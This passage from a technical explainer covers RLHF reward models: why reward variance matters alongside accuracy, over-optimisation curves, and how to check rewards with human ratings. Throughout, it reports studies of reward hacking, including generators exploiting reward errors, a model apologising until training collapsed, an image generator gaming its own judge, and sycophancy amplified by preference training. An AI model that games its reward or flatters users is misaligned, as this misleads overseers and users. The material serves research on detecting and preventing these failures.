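In the simplified model of training used earlier, the push on each output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. At the start, the average rating then changes at a rate of

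rate = sum of probability × push × (rating − average rating)

This gives 0.00625 for reward A and 0.05 for reward B, so quality initially improves eight times as fast with B, even though B is less accurate. B's mistake about the two middle outputs slows training slightly but doesn't change the final result, since the best output still has the highest reward.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes B's advantage, and quality improves about 25% faster with A. Noise can reverse the result again. If reward A came from a judge whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, two outputs with neighbouring ratings would get the right order only about 61% of the time, while the scores from B would almost always keep their order. The proofs by Razin and colleagues don't include the division, so with GRPO the variance itself matters less in practice than its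 size relative to the noise.

They tested the theory on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In place of human raters, they used a high-quality reward model and treated its scores as the "true" quality of each output. They trained five reward models on its preferences, each with a different mixture of output pairs from Pythia and from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate but nearly flat reward by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing variances.

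| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward beat training on the true scores. The advantage didn't last, because true quality stopped rising sooner with an imperfect reward and could then fall. Training on accurate rewards also reached a given quality with less drift from the starting generator.

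Across the five trained reward models and the squeezed scores, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass. Accuracy on Pythia's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28, and the average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The squeezed scores pull the figure for accuracy down because they are perfectly accurate but nearly flat by design, and Razin and colleagues note that the correlation can be positive for other sets of rewards. Among the five trained reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on Pythia's outputs also had the highest variance.

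The table also shows why the source of the rated outputs matters. A developer who compared the first two rewards on other models' outputs would choose the second, which is worse at ranking Pythia's outputs. In these experiments, generators trained on rewards that did well only on outputs from other sources performed poorly.

### The best reward depends on the generator

Variance depends on both the reward and the generator, so the same reward can train one generator well and another hardly at all. Suppose a reward gives 1 to web pages that work and 0 to pages that don't. If half of a weak generator's pages work, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible on this scale. If 99% of a strong generator's pages work, the variance is about 0.01, and most groups of outputs contain only working pages, so they provide no training signal. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that one reward can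 train some generators faster while a second reward trains others faster, even when all the generators start at the same quality.

They also trained several generators on four public reward models, and the best reward model varied from one generator to another. One reward model had the highest variance for every generator and the lowest RewardBench score of the four, 65.4. High variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward is accurate, and this model's own reward rose the most during training without a matching rise in true quality.

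None of this applies to best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice because only the top-ranked output is used. This would explain why scores on *RewardBench 2* predicted the results of selection much better than those of online training.

### Which ranking errors do harm

An accuracy score also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues argue that many of these errors don't affect training and that some help it, because scoring a common, mediocre output too low can stop the generator from settling on it. The same argument supports *CogEvol*'s gate.

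A reward can rank two outputs in the wrong order without doing harm if it scores both below the generator's average for that prompt. Suppose the average is 0.5. If a bad output gets 0.3 and a better one gets 0.2, training generally makes both rarer. If the bad output gets 0.7 and the better one gets 0.6, the error is still 0.1, but it makes the bad output more common.

Reward errors on outputs that the generator almost never produces are also harmless at first, because they barely affect the update. The proof covers only a limited amount of training, and it requires these outputs to be exponentially rarer as the run gets longer. It therefore gives little assurance about a long run in which the generator starts producing new kinds of output.

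Shang and colleagues turned the first of these ideas into a measure, harm-aware accuracy. It works like ordinary accuracy but doesn't count a wrong order as an error if every worse output in the comparison has a reward below the average for the generator's outputs. Developers have to sample from the generator to estimate that average, which takes little compute compared with training.

They tested the measure by training four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families on each of 13 reward models, again using another reward model in place of people. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But the rank correlation between harm-aware accuracy and the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to outputs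 that the generator was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

These correlations are far below the 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy. Chance could account for some of the difference, since this study compared 13 reward models and theirs compared nine. The difference in training methods would also produce a gap. Frick and colleagues used DPO, which learned only from the order of the rewards on a fixed set of answers, whereas these generators trained online. A narrow range of reward model quality is an unlikely explanation, because the 13 models' RewardBench 2 scores varied widely.

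Harm-aware accuracy can miss errors too. If the better output in a pair is one of the best the generator can produce, a below-average reward trains the generator to avoid it, but the measure may not penalize that reward. The low rewards for good two-step questions in the study by Xie and colleagues are errors of this kind.

### What this means for a plot by rating level

None of these experiments plotted reward at each human rating level and compared the plots with training results. The most direct evidence is still the three-reward study from 2020, though its plots were made after training. The newer work does suggest how to read such a plot and what else to measure.

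In a plot of each reward minus its prompt's mean, zero is the generator's average for that prompt. Training will tend to make outputs above zero more common, so the poorly rated ones among them are the most important to read closely, followed by excellent outputs below zero. Confusion between rating levels 1 and 2 matters much less if outputs at both levels are well below zero.

Developers should also report the reward variance for each prompt. This needs no raters, so they can calculate it on hundreds of prompts. No study has established a minimum, but developers can compare the variance with the reward's noise. If scoring the same output twice changes the reward about as much as switching to another output does, GRPO will amplify noise. They can also compare the variance of candidate rewards on a common scale. If two rewards agree with people about equally well, the one with more variance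 is probably better for a short run, provided that the extra variance isn't just noise.

The results also suggest that the check is better for rejecting rewards than for picking a single winner. A reward that can't rank the generator's own outputs the way human raters do is a poor candidate, whatever its score on a public benchmark. If three candidates pass with similar agreement, a short training run on each, followed by blind human ratings of the outputs, is a better way to choose between them than a difference of a few hundredths in correlation.

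To test directly whether agreement with human ratings predicts better outputs, researchers would have to train the same generator on about 29 different rewards, more than anyone has yet compared this way, and have people rate the results. That many rewards would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 from zero. The largest of these online training experiments used 17 rewards, and none asked people to judge the trained generators.

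## Why can a reward that passes the check still fail in training?

An agreement check covers one set of outputs, but training changes what the generator produces. Training favours outputs that the reward overrates, and it can lead the generator to produce kinds of output that nobody has rated. If the ratings leave out something important, a reward can also match them perfectly and still be wrong.

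### Training selects for the reward's errors

Suppose an output's reward is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between reward and quality is then 1 / √2, or 0.71, which most developers would welcome. But an output can earn a high reward through high quality, a lucky error or both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which for averages of zero is

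expected quality = reward × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

An output with a reward of 4 therefore has an expected quality of only 2. Such errors waste half the effort but don't make the generator worse, because expected quality still rises with the reward.

Rare, large errors do more damage than normal errors. Suppose the reward equals quality exactly, except that 1% of outputs, good and bad alike, contain a trick that adds 5 points. The correlation is now 0.90, so this reward does better in the check. But the outputs with a reward of 4 or more have an average quality of about 0.3, compared with 2.2 under normal errors, because over 99% of them contain the trick.

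*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that choosing outputs with ever higher rewards can eventually give no better quality than choosing at random. This happens when the reward's error is independent of quality and has a heavy enough tail compared with that of quality. An error is heavy-tailed if larger values become rarer only slowly. A penalty for drifting from the starting generator may not help, because occasionally producing an output with an extremely high reward raises the average reward a lot but hardly changes the generator.

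Kwa and colleagues also examined the rewards that two public reward models gave thousands of texts, and found little sign of heavy tails. This is reassuring but indirect, since they could see only the rewards, not the errors. A reward with a fixed maximum rules out the extreme case, though a generator can still learn to produce bad outputs that get the maximum. GRPO also limits the effect of a single huge reward. In a group of 16, such an output gets an advantage of at most √15, or about 3.9. But the other 15 all get about −0.26, so differences in quality among them have almost no effect on the update.

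### The curves of over-optimisation

To see how quality changes as training goes on, Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than people could supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against each small model, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and later fell while the reward kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the curves:

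quality gain from best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

quality gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from the starting generator's. The constant α sets the early benefit, and β sets how quickly it declines. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.66 when n is 60,000.

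Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak quality. A penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from that model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They attribute the fall in quality after the peak mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

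More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments went from 600 comparisons to 300,000, which increases the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. In some settings a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and tested best-of-n and an idealised version of training.

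Higher agreement reduces the risk. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares rewards that agreed with a reference model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs, and over-optimisation was most visible with the 73.6% reward. But two rewards that start with similar agreement can differ later. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reward models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters began with comparable accuracy, but the smaller model's accuracy fell much faster as the generator trained.

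### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

A correlation gives no special weight to the top of the scale, where most of the selection in training happens. Suppose one reward ranks the worse half of the outputs correctly and the better half backwards, while another ranks the better half correctly and the worse half backwards. Both have a rank correlation of 0.75 with quality. Picking the output with the highest reward out of 50 gives an average quality at the 52nd percentile with the first reward and at the 98th with the second. Plotting each reward by rating level would show the difference.

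*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows in a mathematical model of training that errors among the highest-scoring outputs affect the result most. A reward that ranks the top 10% of outputs correctly can come close to the best possible outcome even if it misranks the rest.

They tested the idea on rewards made of checklists, which a language model refined by comparing pairs of answers. On general requests, a generator trained on the original checklists beat a stronger reference model 31.3% of the time. Refining the checklists raised this win rate to 33.5% with one pair of good answers, 36.8% with one pair of excellent answers, and 39.7% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the checklists and judged the winners, so the gains show that the generator's answers fit GPT-4.1's judgments better, but not necessarily people's.

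A reward's errors on the outputs it scores highest can be hard to see. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem that was wrong and did not follow the required format, yet a reward model placed it at the 99.8th percentile. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, found that the evaluation of one visual reward model hid its errors on the cases that training made more common.

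### Rating the best of many samples

The rated sample includes outputs that had the highest reward among many draws for the same prompt, and these can reveal such errors before training. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 64 draws is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2. Drawing 1,000 takes more computing but no extra ratings.

If the correlation from the random draws is 0.71 within prompts, the outputs with the highest reward out of 64 should have human ratings about 0.71 × 2.34, or 1.7, standard deviations above the average for their prompts. If their ratings are only 0.5 standard deviations above average, the reward is much less reliable for its highest-scoring outputs than the correlation suggests.

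This test covers only the reward levels that sampling can reach. Developers should record the average reward of the top-scoring outputs that people rated. Once the generator's average reward exceeds that level in training, the earlier ratings are no longer good evidence about its outputs.

### Outputs that nobody rated

If one output in 1,000 exploits a fault in the reward, a random sample of 200 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no example. A 95% chance of finding at least one would take about 3,000 random outputs. Drawing 64 outputs for each of 40 prompts gives a 92% chance, and the exploit's high reward makes it likely to be among the 40 outputs that people rate. If the exploit occurs once in a million outputs, drawing the same number gives a 0.3% chance of finding one.

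Training is much more likely than the check to turn up an exploit. A modest run of 100,000 outputs would include about 100 examples of the one-in-1,000 exploit even if its frequency stayed the same. But it will become more common, because it earns a high reward. If every update raised its odds by 10%, it would go from one output in 1,000 to half of all outputs in about 73 updates.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had unintentionally learned to score apologies highly. The generator learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model was rewarded for searching, citing sources and following a format as well as for correct answers. Its reward and accuracy rose together early on, so the reward could have passed a check at that stage. Later, the share of exactly correct answers fell from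 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward rose.

Learned rewards are known to be less reliable on unfamiliar outputs. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models’ Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward model's accuracy dropped on unfamiliar prompts and dropped more on unfamiliar responses. A varied set of prompts is therefore not enough protection. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds its theory of reward hacking on the same point, that a correlation holds for the outputs of a particular generator and can break down when training changes those outputs.

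### Image generators that graded their own work

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) followed such a breakdown step by step. Some models can both create and interpret images, so developers can use the model's own judgment of whether an image matches the prompt as the reward. Chen and Pan trained one such model with GRPO for 2,000 steps and repeated each experiment five times. The judge stayed fixed in one version, while in the other it shared weights with the generator, so each update to the generator also changed the judge.

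The reward rose in every run, while the average score from three outside preference models fell. At the start of training, the fixed judge had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the outside scores on the generator's images, which would have passed most checks. By the end of training, the correlation had fallen to 0.18.

The researchers then showed people pairs of images made from the same prompt, one from before training and one from after. The raters didn't know which was which. Three people rated 100 pairs for each version of the judge, and a fourth was excluded for failing too many attention checks.

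| | Fixed judge | Changing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval, a test of following prompts (0–100) | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| Judge's accuracy on 300 fixed pairs, before and after | 81%, 81% | 81%, 63% |
| Preferred the untrained generator for matching the prompt | 67.9% | 74.1% |
| Preferred the untrained generator for rendering | 54.0% | 57.1% |

The human percentages leave out ties. The human preference on prompt matching is far too strong to be chance, while the results for rendering are consistent with no difference. After training, the images were still clean and nearly as varied as before, but they more often showed the wrong action, position or setting, which a person glancing through them without the prompts might not have noticed.

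Repeating the first check on the 300 original pairs would have given the same good result at every step, because neither the fixed judge nor the pairs had changed. Over the same steps, the judge became nearly useless on new images.

Part of the fall from 0.76 to 0.18 could come from a narrower range of quality in the later images, which lowers any correlation. The outside scorers are also imperfect, agreeing with the majority of raters on 76% of pairs. But the human preferences confirm that the later images followed prompts less closely.

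### Rating fresh outputs during training

Developers therefore need new outputs from the current generator to monitor training. The simplest method is a blind comparison with the starting generator's outputs for the same prompts. With 100 independent judgements and no real difference, the win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a 60 to 40 split is about the smallest convincing result. Developers can also track how well the reward agrees with the ratings, but a fall in agreement may only mean that the outputs have become more alike. The win rate is a more direct measure of whether quality has dropped.

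*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) estimates agreement at each training step by comparing, for each prompt, the advantages the reward gives with those an expert score would give. In that study, the better rewards generally stayed in agreement with the expert scores for longer. With the weaker reward, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps every time, so a first check at step 500 would have been too late. Developers who save a copy of the generator at short intervals can go back to the best one, even if the ratings arrive after the run has ended.

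Ratings can show when to stop, but using them to repair the reward has diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model in k rounds instead of one adds

extra quality = β × d × log k

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four or from four to eight. Extra rounds don't reduce the loss from ordinary random errors, and α already includes that loss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

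The new feedback has to come from outside the training loop. When Chen and Pan updated their judge on its own labels between rounds of training, its agreement with the outside scores recovered less each time, peaking at 0.50 after the first update and 0.19 after the fourth. Penalising drift didn't solve the problem either. In each of 35 runs, with penalties ranging from zero to strong, the generator learned less than the researchers wanted, its outside scores clearly fell, or both.

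Training worked better when the judge was locked after a short warm-up and the outside scores replaced its reward on one image in 16. This raised the GenEval score from 49.5 before training to 54.4, and further refinements raised it to 60.2. When the outside scores replaced the reward on every image, GenEval reached only 51.5, although the outside scores themselves rose the most. A monitoring score is no longer an independent measure once the generator trains on it, so developers who add one to the reward need another measure for monitoring.

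### When the ratings miss what matters

An agreement check assumes the human ratings are correct. If people give high ratings to outputs that only look right, a reward that matches those ratings will teach the generator to produce such outputs. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Their own curves don't include this source of failure, because they defined their large reward model's scores as correct.

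Flattery can enter a reward in the same way. Suppose a rating equals quality plus 0.3 times the amount of flattery, and that quality and flattery are independent with equal variance. The ratings then correlate with quality at 0.96, and a reward identical to the ratings passes the check perfectly. But if the generator has little room to improve quality and can easily flatter more, most of the rise in reward will come from flattery.

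*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, among the signs of too much training on preferences. *CriticHack* reports that Shapira and colleagues (2026) explained mathematically how such training amplifies sycophancy, and that best-of-N selection shifted answers in the direction they predicted.

Other faults go unnoticed because nobody tests for them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models on pairs of sentences in which one continuation fits a social stereotype and the other contradicts it. The leading models tended to prefer the contradicting continuation for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and profession. An overall bias score near zero could therefore mean that opposite biases cancelled out.

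Across 24 reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race more (a correlation of 0.56), but not stereotypes about gender (−0.37). With so few models, the negative correlation could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that higher-ranked models are worse on gender. The results do show that a high rank doesn't guarantee that a model avoids gender stereotypes. The researchers didn't train generators on these rewards, so we don't know how much of the bias would carry over.

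### Separate questions and expert raters

Asking about each quality separately makes some of these faults visible. If Chen and Pan had asked only which image was better rendered, they would have found no clear difference. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) collect more detailed ratings for an image reward in *Z-Reward*. Annotators score each image on prompt match, realism, beauty and physical plausibility. Each quality has five main levels, with 15 to 20 example images per level. Annotators then compare images that have the same prompt and level, and move them up or down by half a point. The developers keep data only from annotators who pass an accuracy audit.

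An audit like this keeps raters faithful to the instructions, but every rater will miss whatever the instructions leave out. More questions also require more answers. With three raters for each of 320 outputs, going from one question to four raises the total from 960 answers to 3,840.

Answers to some questions need to be rated by an expert. An ordinary rater might rate the wrong mathematics answer at the 99.8th percentile as highly as the reward model did, but a mathematician with time to check the steps would probably catch the error. If experts can rate only 40 outputs, it's best to start with those that have the highest rewards. Where ordinary raters approve and experts don't, the ordinary ratings are a poor basis for that part of the reward.

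Experts make mistakes too, and a questionnaire can't cover a fault that nobody has thought of. A space for free comments may reveal some of these faults. Other harms, such as agreeable advice that a user later regrets following, may not be visible in a single output, so detecting them requires tracking what happens after people use the output.
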